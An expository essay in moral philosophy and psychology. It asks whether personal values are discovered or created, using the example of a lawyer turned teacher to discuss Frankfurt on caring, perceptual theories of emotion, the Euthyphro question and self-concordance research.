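# Whether personal values are discovered or created by the valuer

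## What it means to find a value or to make one

People sometimes speak of finding out what matters to them and sometimes of deciding what to live for. Philosophers disagree about which description is accurate. On a *detection view*, a value exists before the person recognises it, either as worth in the world or as an attitude in the person. On a *creation view*, the person's own choice, attitude or self-description brings the value into being. The dispute belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what value and obligation are, and partly to moral psychology, the study of how people come to care about things.

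Suppose Ana leaves a law firm to teach in a school and says, some years later, that she has found what matters to her. Her friends could agree on every fact of her biography and still disagree about whether "found" is the right verb. What she describes may already have been true of her at the firm, or she may have helped to make it true by resigning and then spending years calling herself a teacher.

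### Values, preferences and interests

A *personal value* is something a person treats as important in how they live. It is fairly stable over time and takes some priority over their passing wants. Ana can value teaching even if she would rather stay in bed one Monday morning.

*Valuing* is the attitude of holding something important. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whom Steinert (2023) quotes in *Philosophy and Value*, describes it as a "relatively stable pattern of emotions and desires" that the person also takes to give them reasons for acting. Samuel Scheffler's account, which Kubala (2017) examines in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, has four conditions. Ana meets them because she believes that teaching is worthwhile, is open to a range of emotions about it (such as delight when a class understands something and dismay when the school drops a course), experiences those emotions as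 fitting, and treats facts about teaching as reasons when she decides what to do. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, stresses that these dispositions are stable across time and circumstances, so one exhilarating week in a classroom would not be enough.

A *preference* is less substantial than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats it as an agent's comparative evaluation, as when Ana prefers X to Y. A preference always involves two items, whereas a person can value one thing without ranking it against anything. Ana's preference for teaching over a much better paid job probably expresses a value, while her preference for the chair by the staff-room window probably doesn't.

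An *interest*, in the psychological sense, is a pull towards some subject or activity and a wish to engage with it. Ana could be interested in chess for decades without giving it any say in how she lives. (What is *in* her interest, like a visit to the dentist, is another matter again.)

The question of whether values are found or made is best asked of personal values, not of morality as a whole. *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (Strawson, 1961) explains why the two differ. People form pictures of an ideal life, such as one of contemplation, service, or power. These pictures conflict, and the same person may feel drawn to several, sometimes within a day. Strawson places these ideals in what he calls the region of the ethical. Morality, on the minimal conception he starts from, consists of the demands that a society makes on people simply as its members or as holders of some position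 in it. Ana owed her clients confidentiality because she was their lawyer. It would be odd to say that she discovered this duty in her heart, and odder to say that she created it by choosing to care. But no comparable rule required her to spend her life teaching, and she could plausibly have either discovered that ideal or created it.

Strawson did not think the distinction was clean, since being moral is something people care about, and most ideals can only be lived in a functioning society with rules. But it picks out the right cases. Frankfurt (2005) sets another limit in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. Nearly everyone cares about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some human contact, and Frankfurt thinks these concerns belong to human nature. Other concerns, such as Ana's teaching, depend on a person's particular makeup and experience, and vary from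 person to person.

### Three questions inside the word "discovered"

When Ana says that she found what matters to her, she could be talking about *worth*, *attitude* or *knowledge*. The question of worth is whether teaching has value regardless of what she thinks or feels about it. The question of attitude is whether she already valued teaching before she recognised that she did. The question of knowledge is whether she was aware that she valued it. A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, and a good deal of disagreement about "discovering" values comes from confusing them.

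The worth of a thing is distinct from a person's attitude toward it, and people routinely believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Svavarsdóttir's example, which Kubala repeats, is a person who judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable literature but has no emotional investment in them. Nothing need be wrong with such a person, because valuing takes time and feeling, which are limited, while there is no limit in principle to the number of things one can judge to be good. So Ana at the law firm may have sincerely believed that teaching was a fine vocation without caring about it at all. If teaching does have worth independently of her, she already knew about that worth and only her attitude changed, so it would be rather misleading for her to say "I found what matters."

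A person can also value something without knowing that they do. Kubala describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time and then lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players. When Spain scores in the final, he is frustrated and thinks his frustration is entirely appropriate. He meets three of Scheffler's four conditions for valuing, but lacks the belief that football is valuable. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football before he recognises it, and that he might go on valuing it even if he still denied, when asked, that it was worth anything.

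One could object that Rafael must have an implicit belief in football's value. Kubala answers that the only evidence for such a belief would be Rafael's new emotions and habits, so these come first in the explanation either way. This seems right, but the dispute hardly matters here, since on both readings Rafael had the attitude before he could report it. A stronger objection is that Rafael may value the excitement of the tournament rather than football itself. Kubala would test this by watching what Rafael does once the tournament ends.

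Rafael's case also shows that when we call a value "already there," we need to say when it began. His attachment existed before he noticed it, but it was only weeks old, and living in Munich had produced it. The same could be true of Ana. Suppose she cared nothing for teaching while she was a lawyer, came to care about it during her second year in the classroom, and noticed in her fourth. She would then have discovered something about herself that changing jobs had produced.

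Frankfurt's own position is a third combination. He does not believe that anything is inherently important, but he thinks that what a person loves is a fact about them, which they cannot directly control and can easily get wrong. "The will is a thing as real as any reality outside us", he writes, and the truth about it does not depend on what the person supposes or wishes. If Frankfurt is right, Ana did not discover any inherent worth in teaching, because there was none to find, but she may still have found out, with some difficulty, that she loved it.

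### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, in the translation on Perseus, Socrates poses a classical form of the question of worth when he asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro doesn't follow, so Socrates offers a simpler case. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is beloved because someone loves it.

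Euthyphro then agrees that the gods love the holy because it is holy. If "holy" and "beloved by the gods" were the same property, one could swap the words and conclude that the gods love things because those things are beloved. But things are beloved because the gods love them, just as things are carried because someone carries them. The two properties must therefore differ. This argument depends on Euthyphro's concession, so it does not refute someone who holds from the start that the gods' love *makes* things holy.

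Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, gives the secular version of the question, which is whether a person's attitudes favour doing something because they have reason to do it, or they have reason to do it because their attitudes favour it. In Ana's case, the question is whether she values teaching because it is valuable, or it is valuable because she values it. Robust realists say she values it because it is valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, they hold that values exist independently of human responses, in the way that shape and size do. Subjectivists say teaching is valuable because she values it, and hold that an object has no value until someone has an attitude towards it.

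Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, explains why neither answer is fully satisfying. People want morality to be *humane*, meaning grounded in human life and within human reach, and also *aspirational*, meaning more than a record of their present opinions. If value depends on attitudes, morality seems to be humane but not aspirational, and if value is independent of them, the reverse seems true. Walden is writing mainly about morality, but the same difficulty applies to Ana. If her caring confers the value, it is obvious why teaching matters to her, but less obvious what she was trying to get right during the months she spent agonising over whether to resign. If the value is independent of her, the agonising makes sense, but its importance to her in particular still needs an explanation. Walden proposes a version of constructivism in which the procedure that settles what is valuable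 never finishes, so value always goes beyond people's current attitudes without existing apart from them.

Mixed answers are also possible. Teaching might matter for Ana only because she cares about it, while the principle that what people care about matters holds whatever anyone thinks. Someone who accepts both claims is a subjectivist about Ana's teaching and a realist about the principle. Berker raises the same point about preference utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to do whatever best serves everyone's preferences. Under this theory, what a person ought to do depends on attitudes, but the truth of the theory itself may or may not depend on them.

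The Euthyphro question concerns only worth. Berker paraphrases it as asking whether values are "found or created". That is fair for his topic, but Frankfurt shows how the phrase can mislead when the topic is a person's own values. Frankfurt makes importance depend on caring, which puts him on the subjectivist side, but his view still leaves each person with something to find.

### Causing a value and constituting one

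"Created" is ambiguous too. It can mean *causal* creation, in which an act leads to a later change, or *constitutive* creation, in which an act makes something so just by being performed.

A promise is a clear constitutive case. If Ana promises a colleague that she will cover a lesson on Thursday, she has an obligation from that moment. The obligation does not depend on a further process that could fail, as immunity from a vaccine does.

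*Frankfurt on Caring and Wholeheartedness* describes a causal case. Martin wants to change the balance of what is important to him, so he makes himself do things he doesn't yet care about, against his inclinations. His decision starts a process that may lead him to care about them, but until it does, he has only the wish to care. Frankfurt thinks the same is always true of love, which people can take steps to encourage or discourage but cannot start or stop merely by deciding to.

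Frankfurt does leave room for a constitutive act when he disagrees with Aristotle about character. Aristotle holds that people are partly responsible for their characters because their past choices helped to cause them. Frankfurt replies that a person takes responsibility for a desire by identifying with it, that is, by accepting it as an expression of who they are, and that this makes the desire their own whatever its causal history. So the same value could be partly found and partly made. Ana finds in herself a pull towards teaching that she never chose, and she makes it hers by accepting it.

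The distinction matters because causal creation is compatible with a detection view. If changing jobs caused Ana to care about teaching, there was still a fact about what she cared about, and she could recognise it late or misread it. A defender of constitutive creation has to make the stronger claim that her choosing, valuing or way of describing herself is what the value consists in or rests on. Berker similarly argues that natural selection may have caused many of people's judgements about value, but that what makes those judgements true is a further question.

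Preference theory has a small formal model of the difference between finding a value and making one. Suppose that Ana, still at the firm, has no ranking of law and teaching: she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps by how many ways they can be filled. If there is exactly one way, Ana may already have a complete ranking that she can discover by introspection or observation. If there are several, nothing about her yet determines the ranking, and she creates it when she settles the matter. Some gaps may have no resolution, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other. Whether someone finds a value or makes it may therefore vary between people, and between choices by the same person.

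### Five accounts of what happened to Ana

In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Iris Murdoch describes two contrasting images that lie behind much of the argument. Philosophers who make value depend on the individual's will and choice prefer the image of movement and reject the older image of vision. Some of the main accounts don't fit either image very well. Applied to Ana, the main accounts are as follows.

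- On a detection view, Ana came to recognise the worth of teaching, or a care for it that she already had.
- On a choice view, of the kind Jean-Paul Sartre illustrated with a pupil torn between his mother and the war, Ana made teaching her value by committing herself to it, and no earlier standard told her to.
- On a constructivist view, teaching is valuable for Ana because that conclusion follows from her own practical standpoint; in Sharon Street's formulation, which Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes, a reason is a reason for someone because the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from their other judgements about reasons.
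- On a self-interpretation view, which Charles Taylor developed, Ana had an unclear sense of what mattered, and in putting it into words she partly gave it its shape.
- On a narrative view, Ana worked her years in law and her years in school into a single life story, and teaching became one of her values through its place in that story.

The most useful question to ask of each account is what it would mean for Ana to be wrong. Suppose that after ten years she leaves the school and says, "I was mistaken, it was never what mattered to me." She might mean that teaching did not deserve the place she gave it. She might mean that she had never cared about teaching and had only enjoyed being admired. Kubala raises the same possibility about Rafael and the tournament, and one could investigate it in the same way, by seeing how Ana fared with a class that never thanked her. Or she might have cared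 about teaching the whole time and then stopped, in which case she has changed and "mistaken" is the wrong word.

Frankfurt allows for several kinds of error. A person may misunderstand the thing they love, fail to notice that it conflicts with something they love more, or misjudge their own motives. Beyond these, he thinks, there is nothing else to get right. A realist will say that Ana could understand both teaching and herself perfectly and still be devoting her life to something that didn't merit it. A problem for the choice view is that, if her commitment made teaching her value, it is hard to see what her earlier claim could have been mistaken about. Philosophers also disagree about how Ana herself should check. On the idea they call transparency, she would do it by thinking about teaching and whether it is worth valuing, not by looking inward.

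## Emotions as a way of detecting value

If teaching was worth devoting a life to before Ana cared about it, she needed some way of becoming aware of its worth. Believing that it was a fine vocation had not been enough, so a natural suggestion is that she came to feel its worth. Suppose she visited a friend's classroom, was delighted when a boy finally understood fractions, and in her delight became aware of something good in the room. Philosophers who hold the *perceptual theory* of emotion take this suggestion more or less literally. They think emotions present things as valuable much as sight presents things as coloured.

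### What emotions share with sight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of emotion into those that treat emotions as experiences, as evaluations or as motivations. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotion and Perception*, objects to the simplest version of each. Feelings such as itches and headaches can't be mistaken, but fear can, since people criticise someone's fear of a harmless little spider. Desires can't be mistaken in this way either, because the point of a desire is to change the world, not to match it. And if fear were the judgement that something is fearsome, a sparrow couldn't fear a cat, because sparrows don't make such judgements.

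Tappolet proposes that fear is an experience that represents its object as fearsome, and admiration is an experience that represents its object as admirable. A person or a sparrow can feel fear without having the concept of the fearsome. Fear of a dog is correct if and only if the dog really is fearsome.

Her main argument for this is an analogy between emotions and visual experiences. There is something it is like to be afraid, as there is something it is like to see blue. Nobody can decide to feel fear on the spot, any more than they can decide to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause both emotions and visual experiences, and both can be correct or incorrect. Both come in fine degrees, so a furious bull might merit intense fear and a mildly irritated cow much less. Both can also persist when the person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal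 even to someone who has measured them, and a zoo visitor can be terrified of a tiger while knowing that the bars are solid.

Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, develops this last point most fully. Someone looking at two equal lines that appear unequal can sensibly say "I know they are equal, but I don't see it", but it would be absurd to say "I know they are equal, but I don't believe it". Believing something commits a person to its truth, whereas perceiving it only makes it appear true, so a perception can conflict with a belief without contradiction. Döring thinks emotions work the same way. Her example, taken from Hume, is a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and trembles, though he knows he cannot fall.

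Tappolet also lists many differences between emotions and perceptions. Emotions have no sense organ. They need what she calls a *cognitive base*: a person must see, remember, believe in or imagine the dog before fearing it. They are pleasant or unpleasant, and moods, goals and culture all affect them. Tappolet replies that awareness of one's own limbs has no ordinary sense organ either, and that perception, understood broadly, is just awareness of things and their qualities. She doesn't much mind if others call emotions "quasi-perceptions". That seems reasonable, but it means that the similarities alone can't settle the matter, which depends on whether an emotion can support a belief about value as seeing supports a belief about colour.

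### From feeling to justified belief

Döring describes someone who watches an adult harshly punish a toddler for accidentally dropping an ice cream. The onlooker becomes indignant, and in her indignation the punishment appears unjust to her. If nothing makes her doubt this appearance, she accepts it and judges that the punishment *is* unjust. She then combines this judgement with others, such as that she can intervene and that it is her place to do so, and concludes that she ought to.

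The onlooker's belief that the punishment is unjust rests directly on how it appears to her, just as someone who sees a cat on the mat believes that it is there without first considering their eyesight. She does not infer it from facts about herself, by reasoning "I am indignant, my indignation is usually reliable, so this is probably unjust". Tappolet claims only that such a belief is *prima facie* justified, that is, justified unless something counts against it. Döring deliberately leaves open when a person is entitled to take an emotion at face value, and what sort of property the emotion represents. So her account explains how an emotion could support a belief about value, but not how often such beliefs are true.

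The account changes what one should say about Ana at the law firm. Döring imagines a friend who can't see why someone's behaviour is funny. If you point out the relevant features, the friend may work out that the behaviour is *probably* amusing, but would be predicting this without appreciating the humour. Similarly, Ana may once have known, perhaps on good authority, that teaching was a fine vocation without ever having been aware of its worth at first hand. If so, she could say that she "found" something about teaching itself, and not only that her attitude had changed.

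Johnston (2001) holds a strong version of this claim in *The Authority of Affect*. He thinks that someone who has never been moved by a particular kind of beauty or charm is ignorant of that value. By *affect* he means being struck by a thing's appeal or repulsiveness, which he distinguishes from the full emotions that typically follow. Affect has *authority* when it makes a desire or action intelligible to the person who has it, so that no demand for justification arises.

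Johnston adapts an example from Warren Quinn to show what is missing without affect. A man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, though he has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge moves him to act, but it baffles him. Johnston argues that adding relief or pleasure makes the urge more like compulsive hand-washing, which is still baffling. It doesn't help if the man endorses the urge, in Frankfurt's sense of identifying with it. Believing that the action does some good is not enough either. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, who hears the words coming out as if overhearing a stranger at a bus station. The lecturer still believes that the course is valuable and can finish the class by willpower, but the activity feels empty. Johnston concludes that the lecturer is no longer aware of anything good in it.

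Johnston's opponent is the *projectivist*, who holds that the world contains no values and that people project their feelings onto it. A projectivist could say that the lecturer needs only to experience the course *as* appealing, whether or not the appeal is real. Johnston answers that nobody can accept this about their own feelings without losing something. If Ana replaced "it is wonderful that he understood" with "I get a thrill when they understand", she would turn her attention from the boy to herself, and the thrill would give her much less reason to teach him. This describes well what people might lose by accepting projectivism, but it is weaker as evidence that projectivism is false, since the truth could be disappointing. Wedgwood (2001) replies in *Sensing values?* that Johnston has not shown that rival views explain his starting points any less well, and adds that affect might disclose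 real values without literally being a way of sensing them.

### Values that depend on human sensibility

If emotions detect something, it seems to depend on there being creatures that have emotions, since it is hard to believe that jokes would be funny in a universe where nothing had ever been amused. But treating funniness as just a disposition to cause amusement makes error too difficult. If hemlock tea gives Johnston pleasant hallucinations but has no such effect on his friends, he should conclude that it is hallucinogenic *for him*, not that they *ought* to be hallucinating. When they are unmoved by something he finds beautiful, however, he can conclude that they are missing something or that he was being sentimental. Tappolet similarly points out that many things cause admiration without being admirable.

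Johnston thinks that a dispositional account faces a dilemma. Suppose that beauty is the disposition to produce a certain experience. If that experience is itself a presentation of beauty, the definition is circular. If it is only a pleasant inner state, beauty is just the disposition to produce that pleasant state. Carman, in *What's really disgusting*, argues that Johnston was wrong to rule out dispositional accounts, at least for disgustingness.

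In the 1980s, David Wiggins and John McDowell, whom Döring cites on this subject, developed a more careful account of how values depend on our responses. McDowell compares values to colours, but says that an admirable thing *merits* admiration, whereas a red thing is disposed to *cause* a certain experience in normal viewers. Wiggins adds that the property and the response have developed together. One can't explain what is funny without mentioning amusement, or amusement without mentioning the funny, and people refine both by arguing about particular jokes. Philosophers call such properties *response-dependent*.

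In *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson (2023) defend a theory of this kind about what they call the sentimental values, such as the funny, the disgusting and the shameful. They hold that the shameful is whatever makes shame *fitting*, which may differ from what people are actually ashamed of. They also distinguish reasons of fit from other reasons for or against having an emotion. It might be cruel to laugh at a joke during a funeral, but that doesn't make the joke less funny. They also hold that some emotions have a similar goal in every culture, even though different things set them off, and that the values tied to these emotions give reasons to human beings, if not to every rational agent.

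This theory falls between discovery and creation. No individual can make a joke funny by deciding that it is, and anyone can misjudge one, so each person finds the value already there. But the value depends on a human capacity for amusement, which is part of what it is for a joke to be funny, though nobody chose this dependence or did anything to bring it about. Someone could therefore think that individuals detect value and that humanity as a whole contributes something to what they detect.

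Critics have questioned whether the position is stable. *The alchemists* (2025) calls it a promise of alchemy, because D'Arms and Jacobson ground certain values in facts about human sentiments yet treat the facts about value as fundamental. The paper expresses doubt that they succeed. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning the response itself. The challenge is probably easiest to make for fear, since one can say a lot about what makes a dog dangerous by describing its teeth and temper, and it looks much harder to make for amusement. Berker also asks why D'Arms and Jacobson restrict their theory to the values they do. The restriction matters for Ana, because "worth a working life" is not obviously tied to any single emotion the way the shameful is tied to shame.

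### The demand for reasons

Michael Brady objects to the analogy between emotion and perception because he thinks emotions do not justify beliefs as perceptions do. In normal conditions, seeing a car in the outside lane is enough reason to believe that there is one there. But fear of a bull, Brady writes in a summary for Imperfect Cognitions (2016), is never by itself enough reason to believe that one is in danger. Fear captures and holds a person's attention on the bull, which moves the person to look for further evidence. A review of Brady's book *Emotional Insight* describes two stages, an initial alarm that prepares a quick response and then a period of reflection that corrects it. Brady therefore thinks that emotion creates a demand for justification, whereas Johnston thinks that affect silences it.

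Ordinary conversation supports Brady. If someone asks why you find Sarah admirable, "because I admire her" doesn't answer the question. Tappolet replies that this has more to do with value than with emotion. A dog is fearsome because of its teeth and temper, so there are always further features to mention. Mentioning them may also be a way to get the other person to share the experience, like pointing out of the window when someone doubts that it is raining.

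Tappolet concedes that emotions, unlike visual experiences, need justification. Deonna and Teroni describe a chain in which a cognitive base elicits and may justify an emotion, which in turn elicits and may justify a value judgement. Fear of a dog is therefore unjustified if it rests on an unjustified belief about the dog. But Tappolet thinks an emotion can still give a belief prima facie support, even if the person has not yet checked whether the cognitive base justifies the emotion.

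Her reply works, but it defends only a modest claim. If Ana resigned because of one delightful afternoon, few people would say she had simply seen that teaching was worth devoting her life to. Johnston wouldn't either, since he holds that an affective disclosure needs testing by a course of experience and action before it can justify such a big decision. Brady's positive view fits Ana's case well. Her delight could keep her attention on teaching long enough for her to understand what is good about it, provided she didn't look only for evidence that confirmed the delight.

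### Whether the emotion comes too late

Jean Moritz Müller argues that emotions are the wrong kind of state to detect anything. In *Emotion as Position-Taking* (2018), he asks the reader to imagine feeling joy while looking at a landscape. The houses and the mountain are presented to the viewer, whereas the joy is directed from the viewer towards the scene. Joy is also a *response*, which a person has for a reason. If Maria is asked "Why are you afraid of the motorbike?", she can give her reason, but if she is asked "Why do you see the motorbike?", she can only give a cause. It also sounds wrong to say that Maria is afraid of the motorbike, but not because it seems threatening to her in any way.

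From this Müller constructs an argument:

1. An emotion is a response to its object's appearing good or bad in some way.
2. This appearance helps to bring the emotion about, so it comes first.
3. When all goes well, the appearance is already an awareness of the value.
4. But "one cannot apprehend what one has already apprehended".
5. So the emotion does not apprehend the value. (When the appearance is false, there is no value to apprehend.)

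*Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?* (de Sousa, 2022) reports the charge that the perceptual theory of emotion is incoherent because it requires an emotion to apprehend a value and respond to it at the same time. The critic who makes this charge concludes that an emotion is a way of taking a position for or against something in light of its apparent value.

The third step is the most open to doubt. A widow may know for some hours that her husband is dead before it means anything to her. Plausibly, she becomes aware of the loss by grieving, and until then she only knew a fact. Müller would say that the death must already strike her as a loss for her to grieve over it. These descriptions are hard to tell apart by introspection, particularly when the emotion is sudden. In 2019, Jonathan Mitchell attacked the claim that awareness of value comes before emotion, and Müller defended it in *In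 Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (2021).

Johnston's account suggests another solution. A gardener imagines planting cherry laurels beside rhododendrons. She already has a general care for how gardens look, which directs her attention so that the garish clash stands out. Her care then turns into revulsion at that particular clash, so feeling comes both before and after the value appears. Müller could be right that the revulsion is a response, but someone who cared nothing for gardens would still have missed the clash.

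Even if Müller is entirely right, people would still detect values through whatever makes them appear in the first place. However, he treats these values as relations that involve the person's own concerns, so part of what Ana detected would be how teaching bears on things she already cared about.

### Stubborn emotions and trained ones

Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists against the person's judgement. Döring borrows an example from Catherine Elgin, in which Fiona has studied frogs carefully and is convinced that they are harmless, but still fears them. In *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions*, Tappolet (2012) treats such emotions as a kind of perceptual illusion. Bennett Helm objects that seeing a half-submerged stick as bent is not irrational, whereas Fiona's fear does seem to be.

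Brady explains the irrationality as a waste of attention, since Fiona keeps checking on a danger she has already ruled out. Tappolet answers that this doesn't generalise, because someone who feels slight disgust at a tiny bug in a salad may look away at once and waste very little attention. Her own explanation is that people can retrain their emotional dispositions over time, even though they can't control an emotion at the moment it arises. It therefore makes sense to ask Fiona to do something about her fear, whereas nobody can train themselves out of seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion. Tappolet also points out that the emotion, rather than the judgment, is sometimes right, as when a person feels afraid on a dark street after deciding there is nothing to worry about.

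But if people can retrain their emotions, upbringing can also train them badly. Tappolet gives the example of rhesus monkeys, which come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys frightened of them. Such learning doesn't discredit an emotion, because perception can improve with training too. In Johnston's example, a chess master just sees a forced stalemate that a beginner would have to work out. In *Emotion as High-Level Perception*, Yip answers critics of the perceptual theory by comparing emotion with this more sophisticated kind of perception. To account for variation between people or species, Johnston suggests that an environment may contain many values, and that vultures may detect some that humans can't.

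However, anyone can check the chess master's judgment by playing out the moves to see whether the stalemate arrives. Shame and admiration can't be checked in a comparable way, and training that sharpens a person's sense of value can feel exactly like training that instils a prejudice. Tappolet herself says, in arguing against a rival account, that emotions misfire more often than not. She doesn't think her own theory requires them to be reliable, but it is unclear how much support a belief can get from a source that misfires so often. Ana's two years of teaching will also have trained her emotions, and if Sartre was right that deeds form feelings, her delight may partly result from the choice it seems to support.

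### When admiration fades

On this view, an emotion is mistaken when it represents its object as having a value the object lacks. Suppose Ana's interest in teaching began with her admiration for Ruth, whose pupils from a poor district all passed a difficult exam. Years later Ana learns that Ruth gave them the answers, and she stops admiring her.

According to the perceptual theory, Ana's admiration was incorrect from the start. Its cognitive base, her belief about what Ruth had achieved, was false, and the achievement was not admirable. The admiration may still have been justified if Ana had good evidence for the belief. When she gave up the belief, she stopped admiring Ruth, much as someone stops fearing for a friend on hearing that the friend survived an accident, but this did not make Ruth less admirable.

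Other cases call for a different verdict. If Ruth's results were genuine and Ana merely got used to them, the fading isn't evidence that she was mistaken. Like the bored lecturer, Ana no longer feels a value that is still there. If she knew about the cheating all along and admired Ruth anyway, perhaps because she was in a sentimental mood, her beliefs were accurate and the fault lay in her sensibility. And if she learns about the cheating and can't stop admiring Ruth, her admiration is recalcitrant, like Fiona's fear. So Ana can't tell whether she was mistaken just from the fact that her admiration faded. She has to find out why it faded, mostly by learning more about Ruth.

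The same applies to teaching. Ana's delight was an error if the good she seemed to see in the classroom was not there. But even if it was there, medicine and music may be just as worthwhile, and she may be able to feel that too. Johnston accepts that real goods pull people in different directions, and that no single experience of their appeal settles how to live. Ana could therefore be right about the worth of all three and still not know which one is right for her.

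## Values found inside the self

If teaching, medicine and music are all worthwhile, Ana can't choose between them just by comparing their worth. Frankfurt thinks this is normal, since something of lesser value may well matter more to a person. So before Ana asks what she *should* care about, she has to answer the factual question of what she *does* care about. If she set aside all her concerns, she would have nothing to base the choice on.

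On this version of the detection view, Ana finds a fact about herself. Its defenders need to explain what kind of fact this is and how she could be wrong about it.

### Caring and love

Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb, and be quite willing to do it, but not mind if the wish disappeared. A person who cares about something wants to *go on* wanting it. They regard neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they are disposed to revive it if it fades. If Ana cares about teaching, she would be troubled to notice that she was losing interest in it.

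Love, in Frankfurt's sense, is a kind of caring, and a person can love an ideal or a tradition as well as another person. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* lists the four features of love from his *The Reasons of Love*: the lover has a disinterested concern for the good of what they love, the love is personal (so no equivalent would do instead), the lover identifies with the interests of what they love, and love "is not a matter of choice". Frankfurt thinks love consists in how a person is disposed to reason and act. He doesn't think it requires any particular feeling, unlike the philosophers who think people detect value through emotion.

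### Running into a limit

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Frankfurt discusses a mother who finds that she cannot abandon her child, though she may be tempted to. She has the power and skill to do so, but she can't bring herself to because it would betray something she cares about. Frankfurt calls this kind of inability a *volitional necessity*.

People often learn about these necessities when they try to act against them and can't. Suppose Ana's old firm offers her a partnership. She weighs the offer, concludes that she ought to accept, and writes the letter, but then finds that she can't send it. She knew from deliberating what she intended, but she had misjudged what she cared about. In a passage that Szabat quotes, Frankfurt similarly says that a person's decisions may show only what they intend their will to be, whereas what they care about has more to do with what their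 will actually is.

An unsent letter is ambiguous evidence, though, because Ana may have been afraid of the work or of admitting to her colleagues that she was leaving. People who compulsively wash their hands can't stop either, but few of them value hand-washing.

Frankfurt answers that people submit to compulsions and addictions unwillingly, whereas a lover wholeheartedly endorses the love and wouldn't try to escape it. He imagines a father who loves his son and has a sudden, horrifying urge to kill him. Frankfurt denies that the urge gives the father even a weak reason to act. The father must decide whether to identify with the urge or reject it, and he rejects it. So Ana should ask whether she would welcome being *able* to send the letter. If she would, something other than love of teaching is probably stopping her.

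This helps in clear cases, but cases are usually less clear than Frankfurt makes them. He admits that people are endlessly ambivalent about what they love, but assumes, for simplicity, that a lover never is. His account therefore doesn't settle the case of an addict who is half ashamed of drinking and half proud of it.

Wholeheartedness may also not be enough. Johnston objected that if a man had a pointless urge to turn doorknobs, endorsing it wouldn't make it any less baffling, and the same seems true if he can't help endorsing it. Frankfurt accepts that almost anything can be an object of love. He would call someone who loved death or misery for its own sake irrational, but he would attribute this to a deformed will rather than a mistake.

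Values probably don't need to be inescapable, either. Frankfurt argues that people who could give up anything they cared about would have wills too empty to be autonomous, and would decide arbitrarily. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that people can form cares autonomously without first discovering something they can't give up. This seems right about many ordinary values. Ana could value teaching for thirty years and still be able to leave it for a good enough reason. Being unable to give something up is a useful sign that a person is deeply attached to it, but being able to give it up is little evidence that they don't value it.

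### A found attitude that creates importance

Frankfurt combines this kind of discovery with a kind of creation, since he holds that what is important to a person depends on what that person cares about. The dependence can be indirect. For example, vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health.

Frankfurt uses a regress to argue that importance depends on what people care about. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an important difference. But then one must already know how to tell which differences are important, and the same question arises again. Frankfurt concludes that the regress can stop only at what people actually care about. A realist could reply that it might equally stop at something like suffering, which matters whether or not anyone cares about it. The regress shows that explanations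 of importance must end somewhere, but further argument is needed to show that they end in the will.

Frankfurt's best example is parents, who see their children as valuable because they love them. Their love doesn't usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. Loving also creates reasons, so the mere fact that a child needs help becomes a strong reason for the parent to give it. The example fits teaching less well, since Ana could say a lot about what is good in teaching without mentioning her love of it. Frankfurt allows that seeing value in something can cause someone to love it, but denies that love requires this.

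On this account, Ana's love of teaching makes it important to her. Her love creates that importance by constituting it, but this differs from making a promise because Ana doesn't *do* anything to bring the importance about. She may not know that she loves teaching. Her role is to discover that she does, and she can fail.

### Goals that fit the person

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, located the fact in a different part of the person. He thought that people have a natural capacity to sense which experiences are good for them, and called its operation the *organismic valuing process*. A baby, for example, wants milk when hungry and turns away when full, without being taught to. Children then adopt their parents' judgements to keep their love, and may come to trust these judgements more than their own reactions. Rogers hoped that therapy would restore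 that trust. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, quotes a passage in which he wrote that someone is being part of their "real self" only when they fully experience the feelings they have "at an organic level".

Unlike Frankfurt, Rogers has a standard by which even a fully understood love could be wrong for someone. Sheldon and Kasser (2001), who build on his work, describe it as the idea that people have inherent psychological needs, which their daily activities and choices may or may not satisfy. So someone could sincerely pursue a goal for years even though it didn't suit them.

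Sheldon and Kasser recall that some humanistic psychologists thought quantitative research on such matters was dehumanising. Kennon Sheldon tried it anyway, and with Andrew Elliot he proposed that goals vary in *self-concordance*, meaning their consistency with a person's developing interests and core values. Psychologists measure this by asking people why they pursue each of their goals. In a related study, which the World Database of Happiness describes in *Correlational findings*, 90 students each listed six goals for the semester and rated four reasons for pursuing each one, from 1 to 9. The reasons were external (such as pressure from other people), introjected (such as avoiding guilt), identified (believing that the goal matters) and intrinsic (enjoying it). Researchers usually add the ratings for identified and intrinsic reasons and subtract the other two.

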